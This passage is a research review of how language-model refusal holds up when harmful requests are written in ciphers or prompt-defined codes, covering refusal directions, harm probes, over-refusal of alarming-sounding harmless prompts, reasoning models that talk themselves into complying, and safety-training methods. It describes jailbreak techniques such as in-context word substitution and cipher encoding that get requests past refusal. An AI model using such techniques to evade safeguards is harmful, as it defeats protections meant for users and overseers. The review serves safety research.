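No published study appears to have run the full test on a prompt-defined code. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) comes closest. Its prompts used examples to teach a random letter substitution, and Frank measured the coded requests along a direction computed from plaintext. The signal fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2-2B. The models mostly tried to decode the text or treated it as a puzzle, so they may not have understood the requests. The Qwen prompts also concerned topics politically sensitive in China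 rather than harmful requests.

In a small test, adding the direction to coded prompts did not change the type of reply. Frank then took the activation of a single attention head from the plaintext version of each request and inserted it while the model processed the coded version. An automated check counted 58 refusals among 120 replies from Phi, compared with none before the insertion. This suggests that Phi could still refuse under the code if it received the right signal. The same insertion produced no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 plaintext requests by the same check.

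Frank did not compute a refusal direction from coded prompts, and the results cannot show whether the model failed to decode the prompts or decoded them without triggering refusal. Other studies also find a weaker signal when the form of a request changes. *HARC* reports that rewriting requests as program code lowered activity along both the harmfulness and refusal directions, to levels close to those of harmless prompts.

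A fuller test of the plaintext refusal direction would use a code the model can demonstrably read, matched harmless requests, and a random direction as a control. The researcher would measure the activations before the model writes out any plaintext.

| Result in the code | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Removing the direction ends refusals | Refusal in the code uses the same mechanism as in plaintext |
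| Removing it leaves refusals in place | Some other mechanism produces those refusals |
| Adding it restores refusal mainly for harmful requests | The model registers the harm, but too weakly to refuse |
| Adding it restores refusal equally for harmful and harmless requests | The mechanism works in the code, but the model may not have recognised the harm |
| Adding it has no effect | The direction does not lead to refusal in the code, or the test used the wrong layer or strength |

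Even if removing the direction ended all refusals in the code, the model might have been refusing because the text looked encoded. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests in look-alike letters could depend on the same direction as its refusals of harmful ones, so the researcher would still need to measure the harm gap. A direction computed from the coded prompts themselves would be useful if it worked, but a failure could be due to noise, as it could be for Bashkir.

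## When a meaning assigned in the prompt appears inside the model

A model can refuse a coded request because of its content only if the meaning of the coded words reaches the part of the network that produces refusals, early enough and strongly enough to have an effect. This is hard to observe in ciphers because a coded word usually breaks into several meaningless tokens. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler case, where the prompt gives an ordinary word a new meaning and the word can be followed from layer to layer.

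### Familiar words in a new arrangement

In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They moved around the grid at random, one step at a time, and wrote down each word they landed on. The prompt for Llama-3.1-8B contained only this list. The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word on the grid was a valid answer. The usual meanings of the words didn't help, so the model had to infer the arrangement from the list.

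The researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 words of the list. They plotted the averages with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. As the list grew longer, the points moved into a recognisable grid. In another version, the prompt arranged the words in a ring, and the later layers reflected this arrangement more than the early ones did. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 of 32 they were on opposite sides, where the prompt had put them.

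Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours in the new arrangement. Suppose a prompt puts "fern", "clock" and "soup" in a row, and each word's activation is a single number. If the numbers are 1, 6 and 2, E is 25 + 16 = 41. If the prompt shifts them to 1, 2 and 3, E falls to 1 + 1 = 2.

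E would also fall if all the activations moved closer together. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four other models in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, and for this reason they divide E by the same sum over all pairs of words. In the example, this ratio drops from 41/42 to 2/6, so the neighbours have moved closer relative to the rest.

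In Llama, E reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. The model apparently represented the arrangement before it could use it well.

A new meaning does not always displace the old one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled order on a ring, the two strongest components of the activations still showed the normal order, and the shuffled order appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted the next day in the shuffled order well. If coded words behave the same way, a model could use the new meaning to write its answer while its refusal mechanism responds mainly to the old one.

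Conversely, a model may represent a new meaning without using it. All the models that Lepori and colleagues tested, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters, formed the grid in their activations. They reliably continued the list when it was part of their own unfinished reply, but struggled when the same list was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a new reply. Their activations reflected the grid at least as well in the second case.

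In a harder test, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. The models got at most about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so those models were able to learn the rule itself. The commercial reasoning models in the study had some success with these tasks but were unreliable.

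Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can read it from the activations but the model doesn't use it there. A harmful meaning could be inert for refusal, so finding it in the activations would show that the model had decoded the word, but not whether refusal depends on that meaning.

### A word that changes its meaning between layers

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, applied the idea to refusal. In a harmless demonstration, they gave ChatGPT 15 sentences that used "zebra" to mean "cake", including one about baking a zebra for a birthday. When they then asked how to make a zebra, ChatGPT gave a recipe for a marbled cake with a zebra pattern. Zebra cake is a real dish, so the word may have kept some of its old meaning. Llama-3.1-8B provided a clearer example. After ten sentences that replaced "bake" with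 "sleep" and "cake" with "truck", it explained how to sleep a truck, and its second step was to preheat the oven.

This is a very small prompt-defined code, with one or two entries and no stated rule. In the main experiments, the researchers rewrote each harmful request so that a single word or phrase made it harmful, then replaced that word or phrase with an unrelated harmless word. The sentences before the request gave the harmless word its new meaning.

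They used two tools to read the layers. The first, the logit lens, takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer's activations. The tuned lens that Epifantsev and colleagues used on multiple-choice answers is similar but adds a trained converter for each layer. Without a converter, the readings are often noisy because models aren't trained to make their middle layers readable this way. In one prompt to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the logit lens showed the new meaning at the replaced word from about layer 55 of 80. It did not show the new meaning in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

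The logit lens also picks up the model's prediction of what comes next, which may differ from the meaning of the current word. In the larger model, the new meaning appeared even earlier at the article "a" before the replaced word. The article's meaning had not changed, so the model was probably predicting the noun that would follow.

The other tool, Patchscopes, copies a word's activation from one layer into a separate prompt. That prompt lists items that each appear twice, such as "cat" followed by "cat", and the copied activation takes the place of the next item. The model should then continue the pattern by repeating what the activation represents. If it writes "cake" when the activation came from "zebra", the new meaning has become dominant.

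Patchscopes has biases too. In early layers it mostly returns the current token, whatever the context, and in later layers it increasingly returns the next one. The pattern itself makes some words more likely than others, and the best reading is often among the ten most probable words but not the top one. Yona and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing each probability with its value when they copied nothing in. But they tracked only the old word and the new one, so their readings could miss a vaguer signal, such as a general sense of danger.

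They applied Patchscopes to 29 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B had failed to refuse, each preceded by ten sentences. On average, the old harmless word dominated in the early layers and the harmful one in the later layers. At layer 12, where the refusal direction has its strongest effect in this model, the old word still dominated.

### Too late or too weak

Yona and colleagues suggest that the model checks for harm too early. They compare this to a security flaw in which a program checks a file, somebody swaps the file, and the program then opens the new one. Suppose a model is trained to decline questions about ferns, and a prompt uses "clock" to mean "fern" and asks how to water a clock. At layer 12, the model still represents the word as "clock", so the refusal mechanism doesn't activate. Some layers later, the representation has changed to "fern", and the model gives advice on watering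 one.

The layer readings fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. All 29 requests got past refusal, so there are no refused requests to compare them with. If the meaning changed just as late in refused requests, timing could not explain the failures.

The readings also come from different places in the prompt. Patchscopes read the replaced word, whereas Arditi and colleagues find the refusal direction at the tokens after the instruction, which can draw on the whole prompt. In the zebra example, the mentions of slices and frosting point to a cake even if the activation of "zebra" still represents an animal.

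An intervention works best at layer 12, but later layers may still affect whether the model refuses. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues saw the opening of a refusal become likely over layers 11 to 25. A harmful meaning that appeared at layer 18 might therefore still lead to a refusal.

Yona and colleagues also consider an alternative explanation, that the replaced word may carry both meanings at once, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger refusal. The shuffled weekdays are a similar but harmless case, in which the model followed the new order while the old one stayed dominant. The explanation also resembles Aziz and colleagues' finding that the harm signal is weaker in low-resource languages.

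Results from the Gemma 3 family support the mixed-meaning explanation. The smallest models mostly missed the new meaning and answered literally. Larger models gave harmful answers, but refused more often when more sentences preceded the request. If each sentence strengthens the new meaning, it will eventually be strong enough to trigger refusal. If the check always comes too early, extra sentences should not increase refusals unless they also make the new meaning appear in earlier layers. Layer readings for different numbers of sentences would have tested this, but the researchers didn't report them.

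Extra sentences could also trigger refusals by themselves, because they describe a harmful subject in ordinary English. An experimenter could test this by keeping the sentences and ending the prompt with an unrelated harmless question. If refusals still increased, the model would be reacting to the added sentences more than to the request. Unlike the overload hypothesis, these explanations don't require the model to run short of capacity.

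It is also uncertain how far the layer readings apply to other models. Yona and colleagues scored the replies by how specific and convincing the harmful content was and reported the average as a percentage. Llama-3-8B scored 88%, but among commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o scored 31%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16% and o1 15%. A low score could mean that the model refused or that it took the substitute word literally. Llama 3.3 70B scored 28% even when the harmful word was not replaced, so the replacement does not fully explain every score.

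A letter code might behave differently because an encoded word has no harmless everyday meaning for an early check to detect. The check might detect nothing, or it might react to the odd text itself. Among the codes in earlier experiments, the closest match is Handa and colleagues' word list, although their prompt stated the original words openly.

### Reading harm through a cipher

A probe can test more directly whether a model represents the harm in a whole message, which following a single word cannot show. A researcher trains the probe to detect harm in activations from plaintext, then applies it unchanged to activations from coded text. If it still works, the model represents the harm in the coded text in roughly the same way as in plaintext.

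He, Sel and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B in April 2026, in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They wanted a low-compute monitor for conversations about biological and chemical weapons, and the cipher test was one part of the study. Their main probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token stretches of text, so that a single alarming word cannot decide the result.

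They report its performance as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the harmful text scores higher) / (all harmful–harmless pairs)

Suppose a probe gives three fern questions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two cactus questions 0.5 and 0.2. The fern question scores higher in five of the six fern-cactus pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

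All five ciphers work on single characters. One swaps neighbouring letters, so "water a fern" becomes "awetr a efnr". The table gives the main probe's AUROC before and after the researchers fine-tuned Llama to read each cipher.

| Cipher | Before cipher training | After cipher training |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal character codes | 61.26% | 97.97% |
| Letters reordered by Fibonacci numbers | 61.95% | 98.78% |
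| Grid coordinates | 61.49% | 97.07% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.17% | 98.94% |
| Random letter substitution | 61.50% | 98.72% |

The paper's main result is that the probe scored 98.85% on coded text, compared with 99.90% on plaintext, even though He and colleagues never retrained it on coded text. Once the model could read a cipher, it evidently represented the harm in a message in nearly the same way as in plaintext. The same seems to be true across languages, since a probe trained only on English conversations scored 99.88% on English and 99.66% on other languages.

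But this model learned the ciphers through 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on encoded everyday conversations and explanations of the rule, which is very different from meeting a code for the first time in a prompt. A meaning learned in context may be weaker, appear later or have no effect. The study also measured how well the probe detects harm, not whether the model refused. It shows that a harm signal can survive encoding when a model reads the code fluently, but not that it survives in a code defined only in the prompt.

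Before cipher training, all the probes in the test scored between 57% and 67%, somewhat better than guessing, although the model apparently could not read the text. Some surface difference between the harmful and harmless conversations may explain this. Length is a likely candidate, because Zhang and colleagues found that character count alone separated their harmful and harmless requests with an AUROC of 65.4%.

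The near-perfect plaintext score also depends on the conversations in the test. One of the study's biology test sets combined attacks from safety testing with everyday chats from an unrelated collection, so the attacks and chats could differ in many ways besides harm. In the other set, both kinds of conversation were about biology. In plaintext, the main probe scored 96.00% on the mixed set and 68.29% on the all-biology set, using a stricter version of AUROC that counts only low false-alarm rates. A cipher test on closely matched conversations would therefore be more convincing.

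### A probe that recognised the requests

Zhang and colleagues tried something similar without any cipher training and had to withdraw the result. They computed a harm direction from the plaintext activations of all their harmful and harmless requests, then used it to score the same requests in code. The scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all four models. At first this seemed to prove that the models represented harm as clearly in code as in plaintext.

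The flaw was that every request was already in the probe's training data. When a model can decode a text, its activations for the coded version resemble those for the plaintext. A probe trained on "how do I water a fern" with the label "harmful" can therefore give the coded version a high score because it resembles that example, without having learned anything general about fern questions.

When the researchers tested the direction on requests left out of its training data, the AUROC fell to between 61.8% and 81.1%. For every model, this was lower than the AUROC on unseen plaintext requests, and the lowest score was below what length alone achieves. With the same amount of training data, the AUROC was 19 to 38 percentage points higher when that data included the tested requests.

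Two standard checks had missed the problem. In the first, researchers shuffle the harmful and harmless labels many times and test whether the real labels give a better score than the shuffled ones. They did, because recognising a request also reveals its label. In the second, researchers compare the result with scores from codes that the model cannot read. Text in those codes has little in common with its plaintext inside the model, so the probe cannot recognise the requests, which made the comparison least sensitive to this flaw. Anyone who trains a probe on plaintext and tests it on encoded copies of the same sentences risks the same error.

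He and colleagues used separate conversations for training and testing, so this problem does not explain their high scores. The two studies' results may differ because Llama had practised the ciphers in one of them, or because the harmless requests in the other were much closer in subject to the harmful ones. Taken at face value, the corrected scores suggest that the code weakened the harm signal. Zhang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion because they had only 100 requests of each kind.

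### From recognised harm to refusal

Even a strong harm signal does not guarantee a refusal. Zhao and colleagues, whose interventions showed that a model can treat a request as harmless while refusing it, also found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at later tokens in the prompt. To refuse, a model has to carry the harm signal forward and convert it into a refusal signal, and a code could disrupt either the harm signal or the conversion.

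Zhang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of damage would need opposite remedies. If a code weakens the harm signal, the model probably needs more or better safety data. If the signal is intact but goes unused, developers should repair its connection to refusal. Timing may also matter, because a meaning assigned in the prompt tends to become dominant in the late layers, where *HARC* found the harmfulness and refusal patterns furthest apart.

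Comparing the directions of two signals isn't enough to show that they are separate. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) at first concluded that refusal depends on something other than harm, because the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in the deep layers of a small model. But the test prompts included many harmless questions that sound alarming, and the model had refused a lot of them. The supposed refusal direction therefore partly reflected alarming wording, and Kwon withdrew the claim. This objection doesn't overturn Zhao and colleagues' result, which rests on interventions as well as the angle between two directions.

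In a later search, Kwon compared only harmful prompts, 41 that the model refused and 29 that it answered under a weak attack. The direction between the two groups was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, but it predicted refusal with an AUROC of only 0.65, about the same as the harm direction's 0.64. Adding it did not restore any refusals under a stronger attack. A probe using the full activations reached about 0.85, so refusal could be predicted from this model's activations, but apparently not from any single direction. These figures are rough because they come from only 70 prompts.

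### Harm or alarming words

In a July 2026 study, Kwon also tested whether refusal depends on harm or on alarming words. Kwon fixed the plan and the list of alarming words before the results came in. The prompts came from public collections and formed four groups of 120, one for each combination of harmful or harmless and with or without alarming words. The harm score comes from a probe trained on plaintext.

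| Prompts | Refused by Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

Qwen refused all the harmful prompts, whether or not they contained a word from the list of alarming words. It refused harmless prompts far more often when they contained one. Some of that difference may come from the sources, because the harmless prompts with and without alarming words came from different collections with different styles. The comparison between harmful prompts is more reliable because both groups came from the same collection.

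Every harmful prompt was refused, though, so alarming words could not raise the refusal rate for those prompts. Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the harmless ones with alarming words. The 7-point difference between the two harmful groups could easily be chance in groups of this size. In a statistical model of these results, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming words by about 1.7.

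These results conflict with the simplest version of the surface view, in which refusal depends on a handful of trigger words. *DeShortcut-Align*, by contrast, reported heavy over-refusal, but it matched its harmful and harmless prompts in pairs, which makes it a harder test of whether a model's refusals depend on more than the words in the prompt.

But the harmful prompts without alarming words were still ordinary English requests, written in a style that safety training probably covers. They could contain many other familiar cues not on the list. The harm score depended on style, averaging 0.97 on prompts from the collection used to train the probe and 0.49 on harmful prompts worded differently. Both models had under 2 billion parameters.

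Repeating the four-group test in a code defined in the prompt would remove the familiar wording but keep the words' meanings. If a model that can read the code still refused alarming-sounding harmless prompts more often than other harmless ones, it would have to be reacting to words it had decoded. If it refused harmful and harmless prompts equally often, its plaintext refusals probably depended more on the familiar wording than the plaintext results suggest.

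## Training that makes refusal carry over further

Testing a finished model can show whether it refuses harmful requests written in a code, but rarely which part of its training was responsible. Researchers can learn more by changing the training and repeating the test. If extra safety training in plain English also improves refusal in a code, refusal in both formats must depend on something they share. The improvement has to appear in the harm gap, because a model that has become more reluctant overall will also refuse more harmful requests in every format.

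### One model at three stages of training

Tülu 3 suits this kind of comparison because its developers released the model after each stage of post-training. The first stage is fine-tuning on example replies. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems. Zhang and colleagues sent the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to all three versions.

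| | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext: harmful / harmless refused | 100% / 45% | 96% / 17% | 96% / 16% |
| Plaintext: harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused | 99% / 79% | 90% / 61% | 94% / 48% |
| Look-alike letters: harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Shortfall in look-alike letters | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The plaintext gap grew almost entirely because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The developers had added contrasting harmless examples to the training data for this purpose. In look-alike letters, the gap rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). Few training examples are likely to have used such letters, so the model probably learned something from ordinary text that also helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones in code.

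The shortfall was about the same at the end as at the start. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training improved both formats in parallel without ever bringing them closer together. That conclusion depends on subtracting one gap from the other. As a share of the plaintext gap, the gap in look-alike letters rose from 36% to 58%, which suggests that look-alike letters were catching up. By either measure, the final model separated harmful from harmless requests much less well in look-alike letters than in plaintext.

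Of the two later stages, DPO raised the plaintext gap by 0.24 and the coded gap by only 0.09, while RLVR barely changed the plaintext gap and raised the coded gap by 0.17. It is unclear why RLVR, which rewards correct answers, would have this effect. The model may have become better at following the instructions about the encoding, or part of the increase may be chance, since rerunning a test moved the harm gap by up to 0.06.

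The stage comparison also had no template control. In the finished Tülu model, most of the loss came from the English sentence announcing the code, so later training may have changed how the model responds to that sentence more than how it handles the letters. If so, a developer might remove much of the remaining shortfall by training on harmless examples that mention an encoding.

In two other codes, the harm gap rose by 0.30 and 0.36 between the first and last stages, but refusals of harmful requests fell, from 94% to 73% in one code and from 100% to 83% in the other. A test with only harmful requests would have suggested that the training made the model less safe. The results for both codes are unreliable because the models often just repeated the coded text. Zhang and colleagues made a related mistake in an earlier analysis without plaintext tests, when they attributed a general fall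 in refusals to the code.

### Training in many languages

Developers can also add refusal examples in more languages. Neuwinger and colleagues did this with the template method behind their 60-language test. They expanded 2,500 harmful English requests into 44 languages, using 2,000 of the original requests for training and 500 for testing. They kept all translations and variants of a request in the same set, so a model could not do well on the test merely by recognising a training request in another language. This avoided the flaw that ruined Zhang and colleagues' probe.

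The training made models more resistant to attacks in languages other than English. Training in English alone seems less dependable, since Neuwinger and colleagues cite another 2026 project, RefusEU, as showing that it carries over unevenly. If a model also improved in languages left out of the safety training data, that would be strong evidence that languages share some of the refusal mechanism. It would not show that an invented alphabet would benefit, because a left-out language usually still has related languages in the safety data and its own text in the pretraining data.

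Neuwinger and colleagues report that over-refusal fell after the extra refusal training, which might have been expected to raise it. The matched harmless requests are a likely reason. Each template appears in the training data with both harmful and harmless words in its blanks, so the same phrasing is followed by a refusal in one example and an answer in another, and the model can't lower its training loss much by refusing the phrasing alone. Some of the harmless examples also call for a partial answer that leaves out dangerous details. But experts disputed about a third of the "harmless" labels they reviewed, so part of the improvement could come from models learning to answer requests that some experts would want refused.

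In the 60-language test, the newer 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, gave far fewer harmful answers than the older one but refused more than twice as many harmless requests. Adding known jailbreak prompts to localized requests raised the newer version's rate of harmful answers to 24.6%, not far below the older one's 31.8%. The versions differ in more than their refusal training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

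### Safe answers that appear only some of the time

A model that gives a harmful answer once may refuse the same request on another attempt. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (ICML 2025) used this to test whether ordinary refusal training can work against unfamiliar attacks. It used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to each request and keeps the best one. Safety improved considerably as N increased, and the paper concludes that the models have enough safety knowledge but that refusal training doesn't get them to use it consistently.

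Best-of-N sampling is not enough to support the first part of that conclusion. Repeated sampling raises the chance of at least one safe answer, just as it raises an attacker's chance of success. A model that answers safely on 30% of independent attempts has a 94% chance of doing so at least once in eight, so even a weak tendency to answer safely looks strong. That tendency also may not come from refusal training. In Qi and colleagues' test, Llama-2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. If that rate applied to every attempt at every request, 95% of requests would get at least one safe answer in eight tries. Real requests vary, so the true figure would be lower, but a comparison with a model that has had no safety training is still necessary. Best-of-N sampling also needs a selector to pick out the safe answer, and the selector may supply knowledge that the model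 lacks.

The results do show that the model can answer these attacks safely, though it does so unreliably. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* attributes the unreliability to training on direct refusals, which are so simple that a model can learn them through superficial shortcuts. The internal features it relies on then fail to carry over to new kinds of prompt.

The paper's remedy is to train the model to write out safety reasoning for each request, following guidelines. An explanation of what is wrong with a request depends on the request's content, so the model has to represent that content to predict the explanation's tokens. This makes a shortcut based on phrasing less useful than it is when the model is trained to give the same refusal, such as "I can't help with that", whatever the request is about.

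### Reasoning over written safety rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a version of this idea that the company used for its o-series reasoning models. The method teaches a model the text of the developer's rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers, whereas ordinary refusal training leaves the model to infer the rules from many labelled examples.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives this model prompts along with the relevant safety rules and collects its reasoning and answers. After another model filters out poor examples, OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules to score the answers.

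For the model that declines questions about ferns, a training example might start from a prompt with the rule "decline questions about ferns" and the question "how do I water a fern". The model writes that the question is about a fern, that the rule excludes ferns, and that it should decline. The rule is then removed from the example, leaving the question, the reasoning and the refusal, so the model has to learn the rule to predict the reasoning.

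OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests in jailbreak prompts and at answering harmless requests that sound alarming. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to safety problems unlike those in training, but its announcement gives no separate figures for codes or for languages other than English. The comparison with other companies' models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 was also a stronger reasoner. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without such training, so attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better.

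The announcement includes one coded example. A user asks o1 in ROT13 for help avoiding the police, and tells it to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, writes it out in English, and compares it with the policy on illegal behaviour. It then refuses. o1 also describes the encoding in its reasoning as an attempt to trick it, so the encoding itself may have made a refusal more likely. Measuring that effect would require a harmless question with the same encoding and instructions.

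### Why reasoning might help with codes

A model that reasons first can restate a coded request in plain words before deciding whether to refuse, as in the 2026 tests of letter codes. This puts the request in a form that ordinary safety training covers, and it lets the model decode the request and judge its harm in separate steps.

Similar effects occur without any new training. In *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), telling ChatGPT to think in English before replying in Chinese, Russian, Japanese or French made its answers safer and more like its English ones, for instance in opening with an apology. This suggests that the instruction gave the model access to refusal behaviour it had learned mainly in English.

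Going through English in this way may be good enough for a developer, but it is weak evidence that refusal itself carries over to a code. A model that relied entirely on familiar English wording would improve in the same way.

The language a model reasons in may also affect how far refusal carries over. Some reasoning models think in the language of the prompt, so safety reasoning learned in English may not match their reasoning in other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small experiment in which translating the reasoning in the training examples, as well as the prompts, improved safety across languages. The mismatch is BlueDot's interpretation and isn't proven, since the translations also gave the model more varied examples of the same safety logic. A model that reasoned in an invented alphabet would face a larger mismatch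 of the same kind.

Other studies support the general claim that safety reasoning extends beyond its training examples. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) trained models to analyse a request's intent before answering and reports better results on kinds of harm missing from the training data. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), versions of Mixtral and Qwen trained on safety reasoning gave safe answers to 94.04% and 95.39% of jailbreak prompts, although the training contained no jailbreaks.

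The second of these papers also found that the quality of the reasoning matters. Its main training data came from several AI agents that discussed each case. When a single model wrote the reasoning instead, the trained models were about as safe but refused considerably more harmless requests. The paper suggests that these models overfitted to incomplete, superficial reasoning about the rules. Training on reasoning can teach surface habits too, and a test with only harmful requests would not reveal them.

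### How deep the effect goes

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how completely this kind of training replaces a model's earlier behaviour. They fine-tuned six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by other models, mostly larger ones. In OpenAI's method, the model learns from its own reasoning instead, so the results may not fully apply to the o-series.

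The trained models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had received a harmful answer on a single attempt received safe answers more than half the time. This is stronger evidence of unreliable safety knowledge than one safe answer in eight would be, since even a weak tendency to answer safely could produce that.

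They then compared each trained model with its original version. For every token of a reply, they calculated how much the two models' predictions differed, using the same measure D(k) that Qi and colleagues applied to the first few tokens, and averaged it over the L tokens of the text:

D̄ = [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(L)] / L

The average was lower for unsafe replies than for safe ones, so the trained model behaved more like the original model when it gave a harmful answer. Pathmanathan and Huang take this as a sign that unsafe behaviour from the original model remains after training. Some difference would be expected anyway, because the training changed refusals and safety reasoning the most.

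They got a clearer separation from the activations at the last token of each reply. From eight replies, they chose the one whose activations were least similar to the original model's. Compared with generating a single reply, this cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful and jailbreak prompts, averaged over the models. Choosing a reply at random made almost no difference. The method uses no outside judge to pick the safe reply, so the information must come from the models themselves.

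Choosing replies in the same way still cut the attack success rate by 22% to 48% after the further stage of reinforcement learning. Choosing the replies that the models were most certain of instead raised the rate by 46% to 87%. The activation method lowered scores by about 8% on maths problems and 11% on a general knowledge exam.

Reasoning can also weaken refusal. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained to reason only about maths or programming sometimes talk themselves into complying with requests they should refuse, for example by assuming that the user has a harmless purpose. Such a model could decode a request correctly, recognise that it is harmful and then find a reason to answer it anyway.

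*Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a small amount of safety reasoning data restored the safeguards of one 7-billion-parameter model. The training data combined samples from a set of 1,000 safety examples with 1,000 examples of science and maths reasoning. Working through a request step by step gives a model more opportunity to notice harm, but whether it then refuses depends on how it was trained to respond to harm it notices.

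### Connecting recognised harm to refusal

Training can also target a model's activations directly. If a model represents harm and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues found, developers could try to make the two reliably occur together. *HARC* describes a method for doing this, based on what happens inside a model during successful attacks.

The paper measured the harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt and again in the reply. It found the harm direction in replies by subtracting average activations for harmless answers from those for harmful answers, over the first 32 tokens. It found the refusal direction by subtracting average activations for harmful answers from those for refusals. It then examined three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B.

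| Type of attack | Harm signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Both signals in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Rewriting it as program code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

*HARC* concludes that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even after failing to recognise the request as harmful. A refusal signal at that point comes too late to change the reply. The evidence is weakest for program code, the case closest to the codes discussed here. The signals in those replies were stronger than in harmless answers but much weaker than in replies to the other attacks. The harm direction could also partly reflect subject matter, because the harmful and harmless answers came from different collections of prompts.

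The training method adds a penalty when the signals do not behave as they should. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harm and refusal directions, each measured at its own token near the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt the penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both signals should reach. For a harmless prompt it is

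max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose m is 0.5 and a fern question gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The harm signal exceeds m and adds no penalty, but the refusal signal is 0.4 below m and adds a penalty of 0.4, so training pushes it up. A cactus question with signals of −0.2 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.1, and training pushes its refusal signal down. The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that harm recognised late can still trigger refusal. It also trains the model to write refusals and keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

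Across four attacks, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The trained models also over-refused less than the originals, and their general helpfulness stayed about the same. In Llama, persona and reworded prompts activated both signals about as strongly after training as openly harmful ones, so the training seems to have worked at least partly in the intended way. The practice in writing refusals may also have contributed.

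The average over the four attacks doesn't establish how well the method works on obfuscated requests. If all four had started at the same success rate, one could have kept about 86% of it while the other three fell to zero, and the average would still have fallen by a factor of 4.67.

The penalties raise both signals on the harmful prompts used in training, but they do not create a general rule that harm leads to refusal, so the model still has to generalise from those prompts to a new code. This training might well help if a request in an invented alphabet produces a clear harm signal but no refusal. If the code suppresses both signals in the prompt, as the program-code attack did, the model would have to recognise the harm in its own reply to refuse, and that could be harder if the reply is in the code too.
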